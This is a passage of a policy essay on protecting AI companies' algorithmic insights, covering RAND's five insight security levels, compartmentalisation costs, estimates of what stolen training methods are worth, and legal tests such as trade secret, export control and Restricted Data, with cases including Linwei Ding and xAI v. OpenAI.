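Suppose a team discovers that changing the data mixture twice during a run, and lowering the learning rate each time, cuts the compute needed to train a model by a fifth. In the code repository, the change is 30 new lines and a few numbers in a configuration file. An internal report explains why it works and describes six variants that failed. The researchers remember all of this, plus some doubts they never wrote down.

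Someone who copies the code gets the exact settings but may need the report to learn how to adjust them for a larger model. A researcher who changes jobs can rebuild the method without taking a file, adapt it to the new employer's cluster and warn new colleagues about approaches that failed. Locking the repository doesn't prevent this, or stop the method from leaking through the slides the team showed to 200 colleagues.

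*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's second report on AI security, uses a training recipe to make the same point. Because one insight can exist in several forms at once, the report describes whole security systems rather than matching particular controls to particular types of insight.

### What RAND counts as an insight

RAND published the report on 20 July 2026 as a companion to its 2024 study of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a technique, method or piece of design knowledge as an algorithmic insight if it is new and makes AI systems materially better, for instance by making them perform better, cost less to run or deploy more easily. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, and the report sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them:

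- **Pretraining and training:** model architectures, training algorithms, scaling laws, and methods of cleaning and selecting data.
- **Post-training:** methods that improve a trained model cheaply, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers.
- **Inference and deployment:** ways to run a model faster or get better answers from it, including compression, prompting methods and software that lets it use tools.

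The definition excludes weights, raw data sets, computing hardware and machine-learning knowledge that is already public. But it includes public knowledge that a company has packaged into a "proprietary implementation". The report's example of public knowledge is backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, which every developer's private training code implements. RAND presumably means to include unpublished improvements and not every private copy of a textbook method. A statute that borrowed the definition would have to state this limit.

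The line between data and methods is also hard to draw. A method for filtering web pages is an insight and the pages are data, but someone who steals the filtered collection can work out much of the recipe by counting what is in it. Reinforcement-learning environments are similarly hard to classify because they combine a grading program, which is a method, with a set of tasks, which looks more like data.

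Nearly all of the report's detailed examples are techniques that are now public, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models) and LoRA. That is hard to avoid in a public report, but it means readers can't judge how valuable today's secrets are.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify six characteristics that a developer can use to decide how to treat an insight. The first four affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much an attacker would want it. The table applies all six to two invented examples.

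| Characteristic | A one-line change to the training method | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work | A few researchers at first, then anyone who trains models | Most engineers on the run |
| Medium: where it exists | Code, notes, memory | Mostly code and configuration files |
| Observability from outside | Probably none | Slight |
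| Transferability to other models and hardware | High | Low, because it fits one company's cluster |
| Shelf life | Until a rival tries the same thing | Years as a whole, though parts date quickly |

An insight that takes few words to explain can be worth as much as one that takes many. The size of weight files helps defenders protect them, but the idea behind the transformer could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

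### How RAND built the framework

The main evidence is expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in a RAND workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. They rated how feasible each attack method was for attackers of different strengths, and how well defences would work. RAND compared the two sets to find where its draft levels were too weak or too strict. It also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature and asked for comments on the draft.

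The result is a catalogue of 44 attack methods, of which 38 come from the 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are there mainly because people can communicate insights. The catalogue has nine categories:

1. Running unauthorised code
2. Compromising existing credentials
3. Undermining the access control system
4. Bypassing the access control system
5. Attacks specific to AI
6. Human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people
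7. Nontrivial access to data or networks
8. Unauthorised physical access
9. Supply-chain attacks

The experts worried most about intelligence gathered from people, including employees who reveal information by accident. They also judged several methods feasible even for the weakest attackers, because those methods exploit defenders' carelessness and need little skill.

These ratings are informed opinions, and nobody tested the defences against real attacks. Four of the panel's participants were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in human-intelligence attacks, but only one listed AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge whether a defence would stop a spy than how it would affect a research team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix they name is about compartmentalisation.

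### The five insight security levels

Each insight security level (ISL) should stop an attacker of the matching strength. The levels are cumulative, and each builds on the corresponding level for weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI tools for internal use |
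| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, managed phones, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitored transfers, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys, two-person access, shielded rooms, travel rules |
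| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, cleared staff, no remote work |

RAND claims less for ISL5, the top level, than for the others. It describes systems at ISL1 to ISL4 as able to "likely" stop the attacker, or most of the operations in question, while a system at ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those operations.

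A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The framework doesn't assign particular insights to levels, and RAND's summary states that it "does not determine which insights should be protected". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave developers to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it. The framework is therefore useful to a company that has already decided what its secrets are, but a legislator who wrote "developers shall protect algorithmic insights at ISL3" would still have to define which insights the rule covers.

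### Why compartments matter most

A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but it can't keep insights in one place while people are using them. It can, however, limit how much any one person, device or team holds, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central principle of insight security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets. He thought that only dozens at any one laboratory needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. If a laboratory has 2,000 staff who all know everything, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the laboratory has an 86% chance of losing all its secrets by Nevo's arithmetic on insiders.

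If the laboratory divides its staff into 50 compartments of 40 people each, the chance that somebody leaks is still 86%. But each compartment has a 96% chance of staying intact, and the laboratory loses two on average. The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that nobody belongs to two compartments.

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented company where an employee who works on data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mixture. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company's systems are better protected, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe sends this employee a summary, because that is all she needs.

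At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. A cleared researcher writes a summary for Dr Chen that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer and flags it as the first between those two compartments. At level 4, two people have to approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrator, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand on removable media to an agreed point.

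At level 5 she may well get the same answer as at level 2, but much later and after staff have spent far more time on it. She also can't ask a quick follow-up question.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate what the levels would cost, but they expect the top two to reshape how an organisation works. At level 4, research areas have no wireless internet. Staff can't use AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere and may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They also have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. Level 5 confines all work on the most sensitive insights to approved sites, which may include living quarters, and requires separate suppliers for different compartments.

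Moving information between compartments could routinely take a lot of staff time. Suppose a laboratory's teams ask each other 200 questions a week, and two researchers each spend two hours on every answer. That takes 800 hours a week, or the full-time work of 20 researchers, not counting the time of security officers or people waiting for answers. Some questions would never be asked. Ten compartments would also separate 45 pairs of teams that might otherwise have combined their ideas in informal conversation.

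Hiring would suffer too. Level 5 requires government clearance or equivalent vetting for people who work on particular insights. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), considers it unworkable to require clearances for everyone at the leading American companies, because so many important staff aren't citizens. He argues that extreme measures applied that widely could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. RAND's requirement is narrower, but the people who know the most valuable secrets are often the ones whose loss would hurt a company most.

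RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Specialists from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, which those from the intelligence world generally thought essential.

A company can't adopt the top levels quickly, because secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up. The lower levels are much easier to justify. RAND thinks many developers already meet levels 1 and 2, and compares level 3 to what defence contractors do.

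### What a stolen lead is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, because of better methods. If a thief is t months behind a developer and steals everything that makes up the difference, the thief's effective compute is multiplied by:

M = 2^(t/8)

A lead of 12 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then achieve what took 2.8 × 10²⁶ with the older methods. At $2 per GPU-hour, the thief would pay $139 million for a model that would otherwise have cost $393 million, and could make similar savings on later models.

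This is close to the most that a theft could be worth at that rate, because the formula makes several generous assumptions:

- The developer's lead consists entirely of secrets, and the thief gets all of them.
- The thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.
- The thief would not have discovered or read about any of them in the meantime.
- Methods improve at a steady rate, and the gains are the same for large and small runs.

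A single algorithmic secret is worth much less than a year's worth of them. If 20 equal improvements made up the 2.8-fold gain, each would raise efficiency by about 5% and save roughly $7 million on a $139 million run. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some of the industry's secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A 5% improvement would save $100 million for a company that spends about $2 billion on training, which is plausible for a leading developer but not for most thieves.

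### Disputes over the eight-month figure

The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the central estimate as 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), based on 231 language models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites several studies, with estimates ranging from a threefold to a 60-fold reduction in compute per year. The table shows what these rates imply.

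| Time for required compute to halve | 3-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.2× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 8 months | 1.3× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 4.5 months | 1.6× | 6.3× | 40× |
| About 2 months (60-fold a year) | 2.8× | 60× | 3,600× |

At the fastest rate, a three-month lead equals a one-year lead at RAND's rate. Other published figures are closer to the middle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study, which is almost exactly the range the confidence interval implies. Amodei said at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year.

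A more serious challenge concerns where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the model 7.9 times more efficient than the older design, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times. A thief who already has some good methods may therefore gain less from stolen ones than their separate values suggest.

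Two changes explained most of the rest, and both matter more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was balancing model size and data according to the Chinchilla scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the two changes together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically. That estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest experimental model had only 29 million weights.

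If they are right, the eight-month formula is misleading in two ways. Progress came in a few large jumps, so a year's lead might be worth little or a lot, depending on whether it includes a jump. The largest gains also go to whoever has the most compute, which makes stolen training methods more useful to a state with big data centres than to a criminal group. Post-training methods may be different, because RAND warns that a small team could apply them cheaply to an open-weight model.

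Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. The historical rate of algorithmic progress therefore mostly measures how fast the field improved when researchers shared their best ideas, so it is weak evidence about how much a company gains by keeping ideas secret.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that the original estimate is about ten times too high, because the more efficient models also tended to be larger. If so, the halving time over the same period would be about 11 months, and a year's lead would be equivalent to having 2.1 times the compute. But the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it misses any gains from reinforcement-learning methods developed since. A range of two to six times the compute seems reasonable for a year's lead, provided the lead consists of secrets.

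### Are the secrets worth keeping?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets mattered more than the weights of existing models. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without its recipe would do little for China, and that securing weights would matter only in a few years, once developers had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected to be extremely powerful. But he thought American laboratories were already developing the methods for AGI, especially in reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and that keeping those methods secret could give them an advantage equal to 10 to 100 times more compute. He predicted that without better security, the laboratories would leak the most important methods to China within 12 to 24 months.

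His numbers depend on how long a secret lasts. He assumed that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, with some extra gains from other methods. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four, provided rivals don't find the same methods in that time.

The best-known test began in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which used a similar approach. No one has proved that either theft or independent work fully explains R1. Brundage hadn't seen conclusive evidence that it drew on o1's answers. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American ones. Toner told senators that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that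 policy shouldn't assume their progress rests on theft alone.

OpenAI's product also revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. No security level could have kept that fact secret once OpenAI started selling access. RAND uses reasoning models as its example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

Open-weight models give a broader measure of how long secrets last. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then, and standard tests may make it look smaller than it is in practice. At RAND's rate, three months of better methods is equivalent to only 1.3 times the compute. Many open-weight developers also have fewer chips than their American rivals, which should account for some of the gap. A gap this short is hard to reconcile with secrets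 equivalent to ten times the compute.

But the gap would also be short if secrets were leaking all the time. We can't tell from the figure whether the cause was rediscovery, distillation, staff changing jobs or espionage. It shows that the secrets weren't giving their owners a long lead, but it doesn't show whether better security would have lengthened it.

Some secrets do seem to last longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of training compute from progress that all developers shared and from advantages specific to one company. Over the period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than small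 developers did.

The 61-fold figure is weaker support for secrecy than it appears, because it is Microsoft's and mostly reflects small models. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may be no advantage. Company advantages also include good data sets and larger teacher models, so some of the "secret sauce" may be distillation. For the best-performing models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The study left out reasoning models and relied on outside estimates of the compute behind several closed models, but compute was still the main factor when the researchers removed those estimates.

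This supports Brundage, who thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive and would focus on weights. Like RAND in 2024, he thinks weights are easier to isolate. He also argues that secrets are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them, though he thinks some are worth protecting for a time. A rival that can't buy more chips has a particular reason to want algorithmic secrets, since a 7.5-fold improvement in methods is one of the few substitutes for more hardware.

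Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy is more practical than it looks. He points to trading firms, whose staff could give away a valuable strategy in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. That shows private companies can keep compact secrets without military security. But AI developers have a harder job because their staff come from a culture of publishing and their products reveal part of what they know.

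He also addresses the cost. A security programme that slows research by 10% might hurt one company against its competitors, but he thinks the country is better off with 90% of its progress protected than with all of it stolen. This leaves out the progress that rivals make by themselves. Let s be the developer's speed with security in place and r the rival's speed without stolen secrets, both as fractions of the developer's normal speed. After t months, the developer's extra advantage is:

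2^((s − r)t/8)

If s is 0.9 and r is 0.5, a year of secrecy gives the developer an advantage equivalent to having 1.5 times the compute. If strict compartments cut s to 0.5, the advantage disappears, and the developer has also made much less progress. The quick spread of reasoning models suggests r is fairly high. Nobody has published a measurement of s for a laboratory at level 4 or 5. Until someone does, the case for applying those levels to all of a company's research is weak.

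Mandates are easier to justify for a short list of insights that outsiders can't observe, that rivals are unlikely to find soon, and that few staff need to know. Physicists faced a similar choice in 1940, when Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. At Leo Szilard's urging, they kept the result secret. It was a single number that nobody could infer from a product. German physicists, misled by their own faulty measurement, relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

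Secrecy can also harm safety research. RLHF is the clearest example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later became central to commercial chatbots. RAND notes that a thief who stole it before publication could have made every model they trained more usable and better aligned. A rule that kept all such methods secret would have denied other developers a safety technique as well as a commercial one.

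Developers can publish some safety work and keep other methods private. Amodei said that Anthropic published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that others could benefit. What to publish is less clear for post-training methods, many of which make a model both safer and more capable.

Compartments could hinder safety research inside a company more than publication rules hinder it elsewhere. A researcher investigating why a model deceives its users may need to see its training data, its reinforcement-learning tasks and the grading programs that rewarded it. Under RAND's level 5, these could sit in three compartments whose staff can't work together. Aschenbrenner counters that a lead of one or two years, unlike one of only a month or two, would give the leading developer time to make its systems safe. That depends on the developer spending the extra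 time on safety, which a duty of secrecy doesn't require. A mandate could at least guarantee internal safety teams and outside evaluators access to each compartment, with the same vetting and logging as everyone else.

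## Trade secret, export control and classification as legal tests for know-how

A mandate to protect algorithmic insights needs a legal test for which ones it covers. American law already has three tests for valuable knowledge, in trade-secret law, export control and the classification of nuclear information. A useful trial case for all three is the previous section's training method, a schedule for the data mixture and learning rate that cuts compute by a fifth. The method saves about $28 million on a run that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations, at $2 per GPU-hour.

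### Information the owner keeps secret

The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, techniques and code, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The information can be intangible, so a technique that exists only in researchers' heads can qualify.

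The training method easily qualifies as a trade secret. It saves a lot of money, rivals can't see it in the product, and the staff who know it have presumably signed confidentiality agreements. If a rival independently discovers the same method and also keeps it secret, both companies own a trade secret in it, and neither can stop the other from using it.

Trade secret status is a problematic test for a mandate because it depends on the owner's conduct. A developer can lawfully end the secret by presenting the method at a conference, and may also end it by leaving the internal report on a server that anyone can read. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction, treats actual secrecy and reasonable measures as separate elements, so a document that no competitor has seen can still fail the test if its owner did not take reasonable measures to keep it secret.

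A law that ordered developers to "secure their trade secrets" would therefore be circular. Poorly guarded information would fall outside the definition, so a company accused of carelessness could use its own lack of precautions as a defense. A drafter could avoid this by keeping the definition's condition on value and deleting the one on reasonable measures.

What remained would still be too broad, because price lists and marketing plans also have value while they are secret. It would also be hard to prove. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned a $40 million verdict and ordered a new trial. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, jurors were wrongly told that the defendant had to prove rivals could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully. The owner must instead prove that rivals could not have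 done so. For a training method, the owner would need evidence of what other laboratories were likely to try, and laboratories keep most of that secret.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case about AI know-how concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's count as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, taken over roughly a year. As plain text, those pages would take up about 40 MB, which an intruder could copy in half a minute at the leak rate used earlier.

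The secrets in the case concerned infrastructure, not model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. By early 2023 Ding was founding a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

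Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

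The judge's difficulty was that the evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese government bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, after the copying charged as theft had ended in April. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October, the government was appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer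 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The State Department has sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports their argument that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. The lawyers also argued that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already made some of the information public.

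The jury convicted him anyway, though perhaps on a small part of the material. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports that the defence claims jurors did not find 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15. It isn't clear why the jurors excluded the 97, or whether the 15 included files that most of the company could open.

"Reasonable measures" may be a low standard. If 160,000 people had access to a file and each were 99.99% certain never to leak it, the chance that none of them would leak it is about one in nine million, by Nevo's arithmetic. A court can sensibly call such a file secret when it punishes a thief, since a victim's trust shouldn't excuse theft. A regulator who accepted the same standard would allow companies to share their most valuable methods with every employee.

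### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Civil cases show how little a company can do after staff leave with its know-how. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI file a new version. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her objection that the suit lacked allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets after joining.

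The new version focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that xAI had also sued a former employee a month before it sued OpenAI.

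These rulings depended on what OpenAI had done, so they did not decide whether Grok's code was a trade secret. xAI could hardly have known the missing facts, because they concerned conversations and work inside a competitor. Developers who bring claims over distillation have the same problem. Because a lawsuit is such an uncertain remedy, preventing the loss matters more, which is the best argument for including know-how in a mandate.

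### Technology required for a listed item

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the Commerce Department's rule, which defines technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item. The information may take any form, including a conversation. Another part of the rules, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, controls technology that is "required" for an item on the Commerce Control List. The regulations define "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

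This test isn't circular. The government writes the list, and a company can't take its know-how off it by storing it badly.

The training method almost certainly falls outside the list, because no entry currently covers frontier models or the know-how for making them. Reviving 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights, wouldn't necessarily change that. The general note controls technology "according to the provisions in each Category", so the government would probably also need to add an entry for training methods. If it did, the entry could cover even early research. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a national laboratory's guidance, explains that "development" includes every stage before serial production, such as design research.

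Suppose the department listed all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the technology required to develop them. A model that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations with ordinary methods takes 8.8 × 10²⁵ with the new method, which puts it below the threshold. A lawyer would struggle to argue that the method is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a threshold that it helps developers stay under. An entry that defined models by their capabilities would fit better, since the method helps developers reach a given capability with fewer operations.

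The export controls also exclude published technology and fundamental research. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, revised both definitions (BIS 2016). Technology is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons.

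If the method were on the list, a university team that found it and planned to publish it could still discuss it freely, but a company team that kept it secret for commercial reasons could not. The company could generally lift the control by posting the method online, but that would also make it available to every foreign government.

The exclusions make some sense because they keep the government out of open science, and most companies don't want to give away a $28 million saving. But like trade-secret law, they let the developer decide whether to keep a method secret. If a legislature thinks a particular method would be dangerous in anyone else's hands, it can't rely on a test that the method stops meeting once it is published.

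### Colleagues as export destinations

Under the same regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Explaining the technology at a whiteboard or letting a foreign visitor read it on a screen can qualify.

This would affect AI laboratories immediately. The team in the example showed its slides to 200 colleagues. If 60 of them were foreign persons and the method needed a licence for every country, the company would have needed permission for all 60 before the meeting, or had to leave them out. A real rule would probably exempt citizens of close allies, though the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not.

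The rule would have some security value, because a company can't comply without knowing who can see what. It would also push developers towards the compartments RAND recommends. But it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they need the information and not a much better guide to whether they will leak it.

The Ding case shows the weakness of these rules, which don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he started copying files. Even if every document he took had been export-controlled, Google could have shown them to him in California without a licence. Sending them to China would still have been an export, but he already had the files by then. A British researcher on a work visa, by contrast, would have needed clearance under any control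 that covered Britain.

### Restricted Data

Ordinary classification doesn't cover private research, such as a training method that a company develops with its own money. The executive order that governs classification applies only to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition doesn't mention who created the information, so on the government's reading it covers a private citizen's idea from the moment of conception. People call such information "born secret".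 In 2001 the Energy Department applied the category to a laser method of enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex.

In 1979 the government made its most famous attempt to enforce the definition against a publisher. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that his explanation was Restricted Data anyway. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly infringing the magazine's rights.

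The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. So no higher court has decided whether the government can apply the definition to people who work out a secret for themselves. The injunction delayed the article by about six months, and the government revealed by suing that Morland was at least close to the truth.

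An AI version might cover "all data concerning the training of frontier AI models". A training method would be covered as soon as a researcher thought of it, and would stay covered even if the developer stored it carelessly or published it. This is therefore the only one of the three tests that a developer can't choose to avoid.

| Test | Who decides what it covers | Does it cover the training method? | What ends the coverage |
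|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The owner, and a court if there is a dispute | Yes | Publication, or careless handling |
| Export-controlled technology | The Commerce Department, through its list | Only if the department adds an entry | Publication, or removal from the list |
| An AI version of Restricted Data | Congress, by naming a subject | Yes, from the start | Official declassification |

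The clause would also cover a graduate student's notes and most machine-learning textbooks. Nuclear officials deal with this by declassifying information piece by piece, which was manageable when the government ran nearly all the research. AI researchers have published openly for decades, so officials would have to start by declassifying most of the field. AI research also has far more civilian uses than hydrogen bomb design. The data-mixture method, for example, might improve a model that reads medical scans.

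Proposals to do something similar for AI remain vague. The investor Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him in a private meeting that the government could classify the mathematics behind AI, as it had once classified areas of physics. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the most advanced research and move it into secure facilities. Ordinary classification would then apply, because the research would be the government's own. Among the federal bills discussed earlier, none with public text would create a category like Restricted Data.

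A much narrower subject would be easier to defend. For instance, methods for training a model to design pathogens have few commercial users, and a statute can describe the category without revealing any of the methods.

### Free speech

Any rule that stops people from sharing knowledge can conflict with the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code can be protected expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never decided it because the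 government relaxed the rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had challenged export controls on encryption programs he wanted to post on his course website. The court added that the government has more room to regulate code than a pamphlet, because a computer can run code to perform tasks. It sent the case back without ruling on whether the controls were lawful.

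So *Junger* is still good law, but the Bernstein panel's opinion is not. Neither case helps a government that wants to restrict insights. A computer can't run a paragraph that explains how to schedule a data mixture. The paragraph is purely speech about science, so a ban on publishing it would be harder to defend than a control on code or model weights.

A security mandate needn't restrict publication. A duty to encrypt the internal report and limit who can open it regulates how a company stores its property, but leaves the company free to publish the report. Courts have also long accepted private secrecy obligations. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that an order against posting code online could be constitutional if the code was a trade secret.

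It is less certain how courts would treat secrecy agreements that the state orders companies to impose. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's review. But he had accepted the obligation in return for a government job and access to government secrets, neither of which a researcher at a private company has received. A mandate is legally safest if it lets the developer decide whether to publish. However, a company committed to open science could then lawfully publish a method that its competitors spend millions guarding.

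### Researchers who change jobs

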